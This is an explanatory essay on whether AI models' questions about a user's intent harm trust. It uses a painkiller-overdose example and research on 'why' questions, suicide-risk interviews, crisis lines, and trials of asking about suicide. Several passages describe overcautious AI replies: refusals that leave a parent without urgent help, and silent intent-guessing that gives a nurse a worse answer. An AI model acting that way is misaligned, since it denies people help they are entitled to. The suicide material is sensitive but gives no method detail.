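# When clarifying questions about intent damage trust with the person asking

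## Questions about intent and the alternatives to them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often receive requests that are harmless from nearly everyone who sends them but dangerous from a few. An assistant can respond with an intent question, which asks why the person wants something or what they mean to do with it. Librarians, pharmacists and crisis counsellors had to decide whether to ask such questions long before chatbots existed, and much of the evidence on their effects comes from conversations between people.

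Suppose someone asks an assistant how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. The asker may be a parent who has found an open bottle next to a toddler, a nurse, a novelist writing about a poisoning, or a person in crisis who is thinking of taking the tablets. All four could type the same words. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, describes this type of message, in which a person asks for a fact about a high-risk subject and may not state any intent.

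The assistant could simply give the number. That would suit the nurse, and it might help to kill the person in crisis. Four other replies are open to it:

- An intent question: "Why do you want to know?"
- A safety question: "Are you thinking about suicide?"
- A refusal: "I can't help with questions about dangerous amounts of medicine."
- A cautious answer: "Stay under the limit on the packet, and check whether anything else you take contains the same drug. If anyone has gone over that limit, call a poison line or the emergency services now, even if they feel fine."

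None of these suits all four askers. The refusal leaves the parent with nothing when minutes may matter. The cautious answer tells the parent what to do but tells the nurse little new. The assistant can also combine them, and then the order matters. An intent question on its own withholds help until the person explains themselves, but if it follows the cautious answer, the parent already knows whom to call and can ignore the question.

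Research on how models should handle risky requests mostly sorts replies by how much help they contain. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see chatbot guardrails, uses five types: flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of models on requests with both good and bad uses, also separates two kinds of reply in the middle ground: those that stay on the topic but keep the answer general, and those that turn the request into a safer task and answer that one concretely. (In the painkiller example, the first kind would outline how an overdose harms the body, and the second would explain what to do about the toddler.) Neither list includes asking a question, so comparisons based on them can set a refusal against a cautious answer but can't show what asking would have done.

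To choose among the replies, the assistant has to judge who is probably asking and why. It can infer this from the wording, the earlier conversation and the setting, without asking the person. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, works through nearly the same case. A user claims to be a nurse who needs to ask about overdoses, and Claude cannot check. The claim deserves more credit in a tool for intensive-care teams than in a customer-service bot.

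Inferring intent instead of asking about it spares the asker an awkward moment, but the asker can't see it happen. If the assistant silently classes a nurse as a suicide risk, the nurse gets a less detailed answer and no chance to correct the mistake. A question about intent would at least reveal the assistant's doubt. Sometimes the assistant also has too little information to infer intent. Anthropic says that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous".

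### Task, safety and intent questions

People who argue about whether assistants should "ask clarifying questions" often mean different kinds of questions. A task question asks for a missing detail or preference that the assistant needs to do the work well. A safety question asks directly whether the person is in danger. Both differ from an intent question in what depends on the reply.

| Kind of question | In the painkiller case | What the reply decides |
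|---|---|---|
| Task question | "Which painkiller is it, and is this about an adult or a child?" | Which answer is correct |
| Safety question | "Are you thinking about suicide?" | Whether the person needs help now |
| Intent question | "Why do you want to know?" | Whether the person gets the answer at all |

Task questions are the most ordinary alternative to questions about intent. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a health assistant that seeks context before answering asks whether a rash has any symptoms, or what kinds of exercise the person enjoys. Sometimes an assistant can't answer correctly without the missing detail. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about over-the-counter painkillers, includes questions from people who want to know whether they may take more but don't say enough about what they took earlier, or when. *What Is a Clarification?*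 (2026) gives a model a workable rule for factual questions: ask if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers, each of which the model could reliably give.

An assistant can reserve questions about intent for requests where different purposes would call for different kinds of reply. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) instructs models, among other things, to ask only when the ambiguity decides whether the safe response is to answer, refuse or redirect. Where the purpose can't change the reply, asking about it is pointless. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is restricting detail about past mass attacks whatever a user's reason for wanting it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Under that rule, a question about intent could annoy a historian and wouldn't change the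 reply.

That change from choosing an answer to choosing whether to answer also alters the position of the person replying. Any true reply the parent gives to "Which painkiller is it?" improves the answer. But "Why do you want to know?" has a wrong reply, and most people can guess what it is. The person in crisis can see that telling the truth may end the conversation and that saying "I'm a nurse" may not. Answering a safety question is also risky, since a yes may bring in other people, but the question names the danger openly and comes with an offer of help.

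The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. "Is this for you or for someone else?" is a task question because the answer changes the advice. The parent will probably take it that way, but the person in crisis may hear an attempt to find out what they are planning. The three names describe what a question asks for, and only evidence can show how people hear it.

Evidence about one kind of question often doesn't apply to another. If a trial found that patients like a chatbot better when it asks about their symptoms, a developer might conclude that users welcome questions, and have the assistant ask everyone who mentions tablets why they want the information. The trial wouldn't support that, because nobody in it had to justify themselves. The opposite mistake could be worse. If recordings showed that people react badly to being asked "why", a developer might stop the assistant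 from asking about suicide, though "Are you thinking about suicide?" doesn't demand a reason for anything. Similarly, evidence that safety questions do no harm, if it exists, wouldn't show whether a nurse minds having to explain a professional query.

### Three meanings of trust

"Damage to trust" is also vague. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call trust a latent variable, which researchers must infer because they can't observe it directly. They also warn that a measure may capture a different facet of trust from the one intended. When a person talks to an assistant, at least three things are worth measuring. The first is what people report about the assistant, such as whether they rate it as competent or well-meaning. The second is disclosure, which means telling another party something private or risky about oneself, as when the parent mentions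 that the child has already swallowed some tablets. The third is reliance, which means acting on the answer, as when the parent calls the poison line.

This division draws on workplace research. In *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues (2024) separate two components that they find in each of two standard definitions of trust: a good opinion of the other party and a willingness to be vulnerable to them. The good opinion can rest on competence and dependability, or on a sense that the other party cares. The willingness to be vulnerable divides into willingness to rely on someone's skills and willingness to tell them sensitive things.

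*Interpersonal sensemaking and cooperation in investigative interviews* uses a questionnaire in which participants rate how willing they are to share personal feelings with an interviewer and to rely on the interviewer's skills. Such ratings fall somewhere between opinion and conduct, because a participant can report being "completely willing" to share feelings without having disclosed any.

Measures of disclosure and reliance would diverge mainly because the two have different causes. Gill and colleagues reason that sharing something sensitive is riskier than accepting help with a task, so it should require a belief that the other party cares, not just that they are competent. In the painkiller example, the asker learns nothing from "Why do you want to know?" about whether the assistant understands pharmacology, but may well learn something about whether it is on their side. On that reasoning,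 an intent question should reduce disclosure first and might not affect reliance. This is only a prediction, and it comes from a theory about colleagues.

People may also have to use a system they have little trust in, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Students quoted in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describe AI as terrible at maths but the only help available at two in the morning. Similarly, the parent with the open bottle may follow the assistant's advice exactly despite being furious at its question. A favourable rating doesn't guarantee further disclosure either, since the person in crisis may give the assistant five stars for politeness and tell it nothing more.

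A study that measures only ratings could therefore miss the loss that matters most, and one that measures only reliance could find no problem. More reliance also isn't always better. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an intent question makes the novelist double-check a bad answer, reliance falls but nobody is worse off.

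### How a question could cost trust

The claim that intent questions damage trust involves several steps. The question implies suspicion. The person then feels accused or fears what will follow from an honest reply. As a result, they leave, lie or say less than they would have. Each step could be true or false independently of the others, and different evidence bears on each.

Sociologists have offered a reason why a question can convey suspicion. Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, defined an "account" as a statement that explains untoward behaviour and bridges the gap between what someone did and what others expected. An account may be an excuse, which concedes that the act was bad but disclaims full responsibility, or a justification, which accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. According to Cody and Dunn, in *Accounts*, people call for an account by asking someone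 to explain inappropriate or unexpected behaviour. If "Why do you want to know?" is an inquiry of that kind, it implies that the parent's request needs defending, even though the parent has not yet done anything.

But "unexpected" is much milder than "inappropriate", and people often ask each other why out of curiosity. Recordings of real conversations are a good test because the reply shows how the person took the question. They may defend themselves or just answer, though recordings can't show how they felt.

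To learn whether suspicion makes people feel accused or afraid, researchers have to ask them. In an experiment, they can randomly assign participants to receive an intent question or some other reply, then have them rate how accused they felt. Interviews provide weaker evidence of cause, but they can reveal reasons that researchers didn't think to include on a rating scale. Researchers need to test the two feelings separately, because the nurse may feel insulted but not afraid, while the person in crisis may find the question kind and still dread what happens next.

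That dread has some basis. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026 to connect users struggling with thoughts of suicide to someone they can turn to. Neither fact shows that answering an intent question has ever led to a call to anyone, but the person answering can't be sure that it won't. Experimenters can test this fear separately from the insult, for example by promising only half the participants that nobody else will read the conversation.

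Survey researchers also see people leave, lie and hold back when asked sensitive questions. Duke University's *Tipsheet* (2020) on such questions warns that people may skip them or stop taking the survey. *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) reviews explanations of why people misreport on taboo subjects, including the need for approval and the wish to avoid an embarrassing exchange.

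Chat logs can show some of this behaviour. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a chatbot for daily planning, has separate codes for leaving the bot's last message unanswered, skipping a question, and replying in a minimal or vague way. These are easy to count but hard to interpret. According to the study, a participant may have skipped a question because the bot moved on too fast. Similarly, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) treats the outcome as unobserved when a conversation stops. A parent who closed the app to call the poison line would leave the same record as one who closed it in anger.

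Lies are even harder to detect, because a log contains the words "I'm a nurse" whether or not they are true. A test of lying therefore needs an independent way to check the answer, such as official records or a fact the experimenters planted. Lies are also the worst outcome for the assistant, because if it accepts a false reply, it ends up more confident and more mistaken than if it had never asked.

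Even if clearly more people left after intent questions, that wouldn't show they left because they felt suspected, since any question delays the answer and some people leave when they have to wait. It would help to compare intent questions with task questions of about the same length. If as many people quit after "Which painkiller is it?" as after "Why do you want to know?", they probably left because of the extra step, and suspicion had little to do with it.

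## Recorded conversations: how people hear "why" and yes-or-no questions

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk. Researchers transcribe everyday or professional conversations in fine detail, including pauses of a fraction of a second. They work out what each utterance does, such as making an offer or a request, largely from how the other person responds. *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017) is an overview of one branch of the field.

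### The two sides of "why"

Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, call "why" questions Janus-faced because they convey two things at once. Their example, "Why did you do that?", shows that the asker doesn't know the reason and thinks the other person may be able to give one. But the asker also claims to know enough about what happened to judge that it doesn't fit common sense. The question then conveys that the act was inappropriate or unwarranted, so people often ask "why" when they complain, criticise or blame.

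"Why do you want to know?" has the same form and is about the request itself. If Bolden and Robinson are right, the parent with the open bottle may gather that the assistant doesn't know their reason and can't see a good one. The second inference is the insulting one, since a worried parent is among the first explanations most people would think of.

German has two common words for "why", and *Wh-interrogative formats used for questioning and beyond* (2008) finds that speakers use "wieso" to request information and "warum" to point to something wrong, which listeners treat as unfriendly. An assistant working in German could choose the milder word. In English, "why" can mean either, and the person has to work out from context which is meant.

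In real conversations, how people hear "why" depends a lot on what it asks about. *Why?* (Schlöder, Breitholtz and Fernández, 2016) takes most of its examples from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British speech and writing. In one example, a speaker mentions that a man is in hospital, the listener asks "Why?", and the speaker says he isn't very well. Nobody seems to feel challenged. In another, a speaker asks whether the listener wants "mum" to come along on a shopping trip. The listener responds "Why are you asking me?", and the speaker replies that the listener had said they would come too. This reply reads more like a defence, because it uses the listener's own promise to justify the question.

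Schlöder and colleagues attribute the difference to what came before the "Why?" After a statement, a bare "Why?" means "What makes that true?" After a question or a suggestion, there is no statement to back up, so it can only mean "Why are you asking?" or "Why are you suggesting that?" People mostly send assistants questions and instructions, so an assistant's "Why?" will usually be about why the person asked, even if it is short and neutral.

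Asking "Why?" doesn't always cause trouble. When one speaker in the corpus advises another to keep some strawberries and is asked "Why?", the speaker answers that strawberries are delicious. In another conversation, a child asks its minder, "Do you love me?" and the minder replies, "Why?" The researchers think the child wants something and the minder has realised this. The child answers by declaring its love. If they are right, the minder had good reason to be suspicious, but the child still gave a nicer reason than the real one. An assistant that asks everyone why they want to know about tablets should expect some people to do the same.

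Schlöder and colleagues conclude that whether something counts as a reason depends on what the listener can fill in. One woman in the corpus says she roasted some meat and couldn't eat it, and when someone asks why, she says it was bull beef. That explains it only to a listener who knows, or can guess, that bull beef needs stewing. Similarly, the nurse who answers "I'm on nights in paediatrics" relies on the assistant to see why someone in that job would need to know toxic doses. If it doesn't, the nurse's honest answer hasn't helped.

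### Why people hold the question back

Conversation analysts call some actions "preferred" and others "dispreferred", terms that describe how people normally carry out an action, not what they want. Accepting an invitation is preferred because people usually do it quickly and plainly, while declining is dispreferred because they usually do it late, with hedges and an excuse. Pillet-Shore cites a 2010 finding by Robinson and Bolden that asking someone outright to account for their own conduct is also dispreferred. Such questions are frequently critical of the listener, and speakers withhold or delay them.

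The delay gives the other person a chance to explain without being asked. An assistant usually doesn't allow this, because it replies within seconds and may open with its question. Pillet-Shore notes that a quick, unsoftened refusal of an invitation can sound rude. A quick, unsoftened "Why do you want to know?" probably can too, though this extrapolates from refusals to questions. If the assistant gives a cautious answer first, the nurse can mention their job in the next message, as people often do when given the chance.

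People can also often work out what someone wants without asking. In a phone call that Pillet-Shore reproduces, Donny tells Marcia that his car has stalled, where he is, and that he has to open up the bank. He pauses several times but never asks for help. Marcia works out what he wants and says that she would help, except that she has to leave in about five minutes. If she had asked "Why are you telling me this?", she would have learned nothing new and sounded cold. But Donny's intent was easier to infer than the intent behind the painkiller question, which could come from four different askers, because Marcia seems to know him and a stalled car suggests one obvious request.

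People also ask "Why?" in everyday conversation much as the assistant does. Someone who hears "Are you gonna be around this weekend?" may reply "Why?" because their answer depends on what the other person is about to propose. Pillet-Shore classes this as a hedge. It needn't imply that the other person has done anything wrong. But someone who hedges about their weekend is protecting their own time, whereas an assistant that hedges about an overdose figure is trying to keep the asker from harming themselves or someone else, so its "Why?" is harder to take as a mere hedge.

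The best counter-evidence comes from *The use of why questions in child and adolescent mental health assessments*, which examines how children respond when a clinician asks them "why". The children usually gave a reason if the question came at a suitable point, followed up on something they had just said, and concerned something they could be expected to know. If any of these conditions was missing, they rarely gave a reason. So "why" can get an explanation even from a child in a strange and probably uncomfortable setting.

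An intent question should easily meet two of those conditions, since it refers to what the person has just asked and nobody knows their reasons better than they do. It is less clear that it meets the condition about timing, because it comes when the person expects an answer. People at an assessment also expect questions, while someone who types a factual query mostly expects a fact. A child's explanation doesn't show that the child was happy to give it.

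### How phrasing tilts a yes-or-no answer

A safety question such as "Are you thinking about suicide?" doesn't ask for a reason, but it can still fail, less noticeably, because yes-or-no questions favour one answer. Pillet-Shore explains that "Are you married?" favours yes, while "You're not married, are you?" and questions containing "any", "ever", "yet" or "at all" favour no. People tend to give the favoured answer at once, and to delay and soften the other.

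Speakers adjust their questions as they go. In one recording, someone asks another person whether they can walk, hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and then asks whether it would be too hard. The other person can now admit the problem by saying yes instead of no.

The answer a yes-or-no question leans toward matters more when the subject is suicide. For *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) screened recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient appointments in the UK and found 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts, in 77 appointments with 35 psychiatrists. Of the 77 patients, 70 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and 7 of depression. Every exchange opened with a yes-or-no question, and 75% of these questions were phrased negatively, inviting the patient to confirm they were *not* suicidal. The difference in wording can be small.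 The paper classes "Do you feel life is not worth living?" as positively phrased, but a very similar question as negative because the psychiatrist added "ever".

| Phrasing of the question | "No" | "Yes" | A story instead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, such as "No thoughts of harming yourself?" | 41 | 6 | 15 | 62 |
| Positive, such as "Do you feel life is not worth living?" | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |

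Patients said no to 66% of the negative questions and 43% of the positive ones, a difference the paper's abstract reports as significant (chi-square 7.2, p = 0.016). The results section gives slightly different figures (6.5 and 0.013) that lead to the same conclusion. Patients said yes to 38% of the positive questions and 10% of the negative ones. McCabe and colleagues say that positive phrasing did not make patients more likely to say they were suicidal, which is true in the sense that answers to positive questions split almost evenly, with 8 yes and 9 no. Since nobody knows which patients were suicidal at the time, the counts alone can't show whether negative questions led some suicidal patients to say no or positive questions led a few who weren't suicidal to say yes.

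When patients answered "no", as they did in 60% of the exchanges, the psychiatrist moved on to another topic, whereas a "yes" led to a detailed assessment. A small additional sample of 46 visits to family doctors contained only six questions about suicidal thoughts, four of which invited the patient to confirm that all was well.

The phrasing may have reflected how patients were doing rather than influenced their answers. A psychiatrist who can see that a patient is doing well may ask "No thoughts of harming yourself?" and get a truthful no. McCabe and colleagues checked for this and found that patients who reported more suicidal thoughts on a symptom scale were not significantly more likely to get a positively phrased question (p = 0.23). That is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they had scores for only 66 patients, about 16 of whom were in the more suicidal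 group. Habit also seems to matter, since 24 psychiatrists always used negative phrasing and 7 always used positive, although many of them appear in the data only once or twice.

McCabe and colleagues cite a randomised trial that provides better evidence of cause, though on a milder subject. Doctors asked patients whether they had other concerns to discuss, using either "some" or "any" in the question. Using "some" was significantly better at bringing out concerns that patients would otherwise have left without raising. One word can therefore change what people tell a doctor, although admitting to a second complaint is easier than admitting to thoughts of suicide.

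### When the answer is a story

About a quarter of the psychiatric patients said something about how life had been instead of answering yes or no, usually in a way that conveyed mixed feelings. The psychiatrists tended to treat this as unfinished and pressed for a one-word answer.

McCabe and colleagues describe one such case. A psychiatrist asks a woman whether she ever feels that life isn't worth living. She is crying, and says that at the moment she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist tries to clarify what she means by suggesting that she wants to turn her mind off, but she carries on describing her difficulties. After about another minute, the psychiatrist says "I need to ask you" and tries twice more, the second time with "Have you ever actually had suicidal thoughts". She says she doesn't really know. The psychiatrist then moves from thoughts to actions, and suggests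 that she has never actually done anything to harm herself. She agrees, the psychiatrist says "okay", and they go on to other symptoms.

The woman had said something alarming in her own words, but the exchange ended with a reassuring "no" to a narrower question. This happened even though nobody accused anyone and the psychiatrist presented the question as an obligation, much as crisis counsellors do when a rule requires them to ask. An assistant could make the same mistake if it treated "Are you thinking about suicide?" as an item on a form and kept asking until it got a usable reply.

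The researchers also see why a patient might prefer to tell a story. Answering no could mean going without care they need, while answering yes could lead to more intrusive questions, closer observation, a formal assessment or even the loss of their children. A story lets them reveal some of the trouble without committing to either answer.

### What helped disclosure in an emergency department

Many of the outpatients who said no were presumably telling the truth. The emergency department is a harder test, because every patient in the next study had come there with suicidal thoughts or after harming themselves. In *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023) video-recorded 46 assessments in one English hospital, with 45 patients and 23 clinicians. They analysed 55 exchanges, each made up of a clinician's first question about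 self-harm thoughts, plans or future risk and the patient's answer.

Of the 55 questions, 46 were closed, calling for a yes or a no. Patients answered most of these (72%) minimally and then fell silent. Their answers again tended to match the one the question invited. After questions that invited a no, such as "Any plans?", 2 of 26 answers (8%) disclosed self-harm. After questions that invited a yes, such as "Are you feeling suicidal?", 12 of 20 did (60%, though the paper reports 65%). A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the clinicians chose their own wording here too, and may have asked more directly when a patient seemed worse.

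Some of the reassuring answers were also unconvincing. The researchers counted a patient as disengaged if they showed at least three signs such as a flat voice, a turned-away gaze or unusually quiet speech. Patients were disengaged in 7 of the 20 reassuring answers they gave to questions that invited a no, and in 1 of the 9 they gave to questions that invited a yes. When a clinician asked one woman whether she would be okay overnight, she confirmed that she would, then looked at the floor and nodded in silence.

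The nine open questions, which began with words like "what" or "how", drew longer answers in which patients often described conflicting feelings. For example, "What are your thoughts about wanting to die?" avoids the word "why" but still invites the kind of story that the outpatient psychiatrists had tried to close down.

Clinicians often asked patients to predict whether they would harm themselves again or to say that they could keep themselves safe. Patients hesitated, hedged or said they didn't know. One replied that he'd like to say no but didn't think he could guarantee it. Clinicians asked about the future without requiring a prediction in only three cases. In one, the clinician asked a patient whether she was scared that she might hurt herself, and she immediately said yes.

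An assistant that asks a person in crisis "What are you going to do with this information?" is asking for a prediction they may not be able to make honestly. They may want to know how many tablets would be dangerous partly because they haven't decided anything. If the assistant insists on an answer, it will get a guess or a reassurance, neither of which is much use. The person can at least answer a question about how they feel about the tablets right now.

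Six of the closed questions also showed patients what depended on their reply. A clinician might ask, "if you went home now, would you do anything to harm yourself?" Most patients want to leave after a long wait, and McCabe and colleagues think that some will say whatever gets them out. They didn't compare disclosure after these six questions with disclosure after the rest, so this is only a suspicion, though a reasonable one. Still, of all the questions in the recordings, these six are most like "Why do you want to know?" asked by an assistant before it answers, because in both cases the person can see which reply will get them what they want.

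### Naming a feeling before asking

Helpline workers have to get from listening to asking about risk, and the change of tack can jar. *Sounds like a really scary time for you* (2025), a conference paper on recorded calls to a British mental health charity, describes one way they manage it. The call-taker names a feeling that the caller seems to have, as in the title, and then begins the new task, which may be a risk assessment or a referral to another service. The remark shows the caller that someone has been listening, and this prepares the ground for a question that might otherwise seem to come from a form. It doesn't always work, since callers can resist the change of direction. (Counsellors also use such remarks in place of questions, a technique central to motivational interviewing.)

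Other clinicians do something similar. *Morality and emotion in therapy clients' accounts for suicidality* (2024) reviews earlier recordings in which practitioners built on talk about emotions to lead up to questions about suicide. On one suicide helpline, call-takers described suicidal thoughts as a feeling, which let them sympathise with the caller without endorsing suicide.

The paper's own recordings suggest that how a psychologist responds to the answer also matters. The paper examines four first sessions with psychologists in Australia in which clients described a suicide attempt that they had survived or called off. In one session, the psychologist asked only about past suicidal thoughts. The client explained how bullying at school and then an assault by a relative had led up to an attempt, and paused several times as if waiting for a response to these wrongs. The psychologist did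 little more than signal the client to continue. Across the four sessions, the psychologists responded to how events had affected the clients but didn't address whether other people had treated them badly.

Four sessions are too few to show how common this is, but they make the contrast between safety questions and intent questions less clear. These clients justified themselves without being asked to, presumably because they expected to be judged. The review reports a similar pattern in family doctors' surgeries, where patients who admitted to thoughts of suicide often added that they knew what it would do to others. If a question about suicide can prompt a defence even without a "why", an assistant should be careful about how it responds to the answer as well as how it asks.

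Naming a feeling may be harder for an assistant than for a call-taker, who has usually listened for several minutes before saying "Sounds like a really scary time for you". An assistant that has seen only one line about tablets would be guessing. The remark would suit the parent and perhaps the person in crisis, but the nurse would find it odd.

### From speech to typed messages

These recordings are all of conversations between people, mostly in Britain and mostly in clinics. Many of the people approached declined to take part, and in the outpatient study fewer than half of the patients agreed. When a patient answers "yes", a clinician can offer a bed or a referral, or keep the patient from going home. Someone typing to an assistant may be less afraid to answer honestly, or more afraid because they don't know who will read the answer.

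Much of what guided the speakers is also missing from text. The person who asked about walking rephrased the question because of a 0.4-second silence. A chat doesn't show such a pause, and a slow reply may only mean that the parent is holding a toddler. The woman who said she would be okay overnight looked at the floor, which showed she didn't mean it. A typed "yes, I'll be fine" would have looked sincere. An assistant is therefore less likely than a clinician to notice a problem with its question, and has more reason to get the wording right at the start.

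The wording, at least, can also be used in text. An assistant that needs to ask about suicide can write "Are you thinking about suicide?" instead of "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" It can also leave out "any" and "at all". The effect may be smaller in text than in a hospital, but the change is easy to make.

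## Crisis lines: the duty to ask about suicide

In most of the outpatient appointments that McCabe and colleagues screened, the psychiatrist didn't ask about suicidal thoughts. Counsellors on the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of crisis centres that people in the United States can phone, text or message online, must ask about suicide in every conversation. Crisis lines offer the strongest case for asking, because their counsellors ask the most alarming safety question of people who can hang up.

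### What 988 counsellors have to do

The rules come from 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), revised in 2024. Counsellors begin with "active engagement", deliberately building a connection with the person. They can't assess risk accurately without it, according to the policy's supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*.

They must then ask everyone about "any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today". They must also ask, "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors can use their own words as long as they get the same information. The guide recommends asking early, within about five minutes on the phone or five to seven messages in a chat, because someone who has already swallowed tablets may need help before the conversation continues.

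Asking about the past few days also lets people who aren't ready to discuss today start with something slightly less painful. According to the guide, this should increase trust and lead people to disclose current thoughts, though it cites no study. Both questions contain "any", which tends to prompt people to answer no. Counsellors don't have to use the exact wording, so they can leave that word out.

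If the person says yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, the counsellor must carry out a safety assessment. It covers desire to die, intent to act, the capability to do it, and "buffers", meaning whatever is holding the person back. The counsellor is supposed to listen to the person's story first, clarify what is missing, and then work out a safety plan with them. The plan might include warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make the person's surroundings safer. If the person says they have harmed themselves today, the counsellor has to find out at once whether a suicide attempt is in progress.

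The 988 questions are very different from "Why do you want to know?" because callers never have to justify their call. Someone who answers no to both can still talk about whatever made them ring and get help.

For *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, Williams, Kloess and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work for three British helplines and online counselling services. One of them tells callers that they sound as if they're really struggling, then asks whether they are having thoughts of suicide. The usual replies are "No, that's not what I meant" and "Yes, actually, I am". Neither reply sounds insulted, but these are staff recollections, and staff may not know why other callers hung up.

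### Does asking plant the idea?

Many people fear that asking someone about suicide could give them the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* (Nugent, Ballard and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. If asking did increase risk, the 988 rule would be dangerous, and so would an assistant that asked everyone who mentions tablets whether they are suicidal.

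In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) tested this with a randomised trial. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment or test itself.) They gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State two mental health surveys, two days apart. They randomised whole classes, so that 1,172 students got questions about suicide in the first survey and 1,170 didn't. Both groups answered questions about suicidal thoughts in the second survey.

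The questions had no detectable effect on distress or suicidal thoughts. Immediately after the first survey, the students who had seen them averaged 5.5 for distress and the others 5.1, on a scale from -12 to 60. Two days later the averages were 4.3 and 3.9. In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions and 3.9% of the others reported suicidal thoughts since the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). According to Psychiatric News, the groups also had nearly identical average scores, 6.5 and 6.6 out of 90, on a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts.

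The trial can't rule out a small harm. A rough calculation from those percentages suggests the increase could be as large as about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for the randomisation of whole classes. But students with symptoms of depression, whom people would worry about most, did no worse. Of 544 such students, 18.9% of those who had seen the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, against 23.8% of those who hadn't. That gap could also be due to chance. Gould thinks the question may have relieved students who were afraid to raise the subject themselves.

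Later reviews mostly agree. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies and even found small benefits. Suicidal thoughts fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = -0.13), and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower (odds ratio 0.714). The results are less impressive when separated by type of study, as they are in the National Elf Service's summary of the review, *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*.

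| Outcome | Same people, before and after | People exposed to suicide content against people not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | No increase; small fall after interviews (5,562 people) | No increase (3,430 people) |
| Suicidal thoughts | Small fall (3,699 people) | No effect (7,398 people) |
| Suicide attempts | Not reported | Fewer attempts among those exposed (5,261 people) |

The fall in suicidal thoughts appears only in the before-and-after studies. People who join a study when they feel terrible often feel a bit better later, whatever anyone asks them, so comparisons with people who weren't asked about suicide are more informative. Those comparisons show no effect on suicidal thoughts. The finding about attempts also comes from such comparisons, but only four samples. It is safer to conclude that asking does no measurable harm on average than that it helps.

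Other reviews support the more modest conclusion. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They want more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. The reviews probably include many of the same studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

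An assistant might also ask the same person many times. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues in which 192 children, mostly aged about 10, answered screening questions for a year. Children with a history of suicidal thoughts answered weekly and the others monthly. Neither group showed a significant increase in suicidal thoughts, although the estimate for children without a history was a slight increase (odds ratio 1.04, p = 0.067). Every child was asked, so the study can't show what would have happened without the questions.

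Some people can also react badly even when the average doesn't change. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues, 2023), 82 people with current suicidal thoughts answered questions four times a day for three weeks. Their mood ratings didn't change overall, and 69% described the experience as positive. But 22% said afterwards that it had worsened their mood, and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects. This is far more questioning than one question in a chat, but the people most likely to need a safety question may also be the ones who find repeated questions hardest.

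None of this research shows whether a question about suicide damages trust. The trials and reviews measured outcomes such as distress, suicidal thoughts and attempts, but not whether people thought less of the person asking, told them less afterwards or ended the conversation. Gould's students were filling in a form in school, so they could hardly have left. *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*, which uses data from the same screening programme, reports that the students had also given written assent beforehand and that their parents could opt them out.

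### What researchers heard on the calls

Studies of live calls come closer to measuring trust, because callers can hang up. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews several silent monitoring studies, in which researchers listen to calls and rate them without taking part. In one of these, by Mishara and colleagues (2007), observers rated 1,431 crisis calls to a US network in 2003 and 2004.

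Callers' moods improved more when the helper was supportive and made good contact with them. Calls in which the helper was empathetic, respectful and collaborative also had better outcome ratings and fewer hang-ups. This doesn't prove that the helper's manner kept people on the line, because it's easier to be warm towards a caller who is already calming down, and some angry callers would hang up on anyone.

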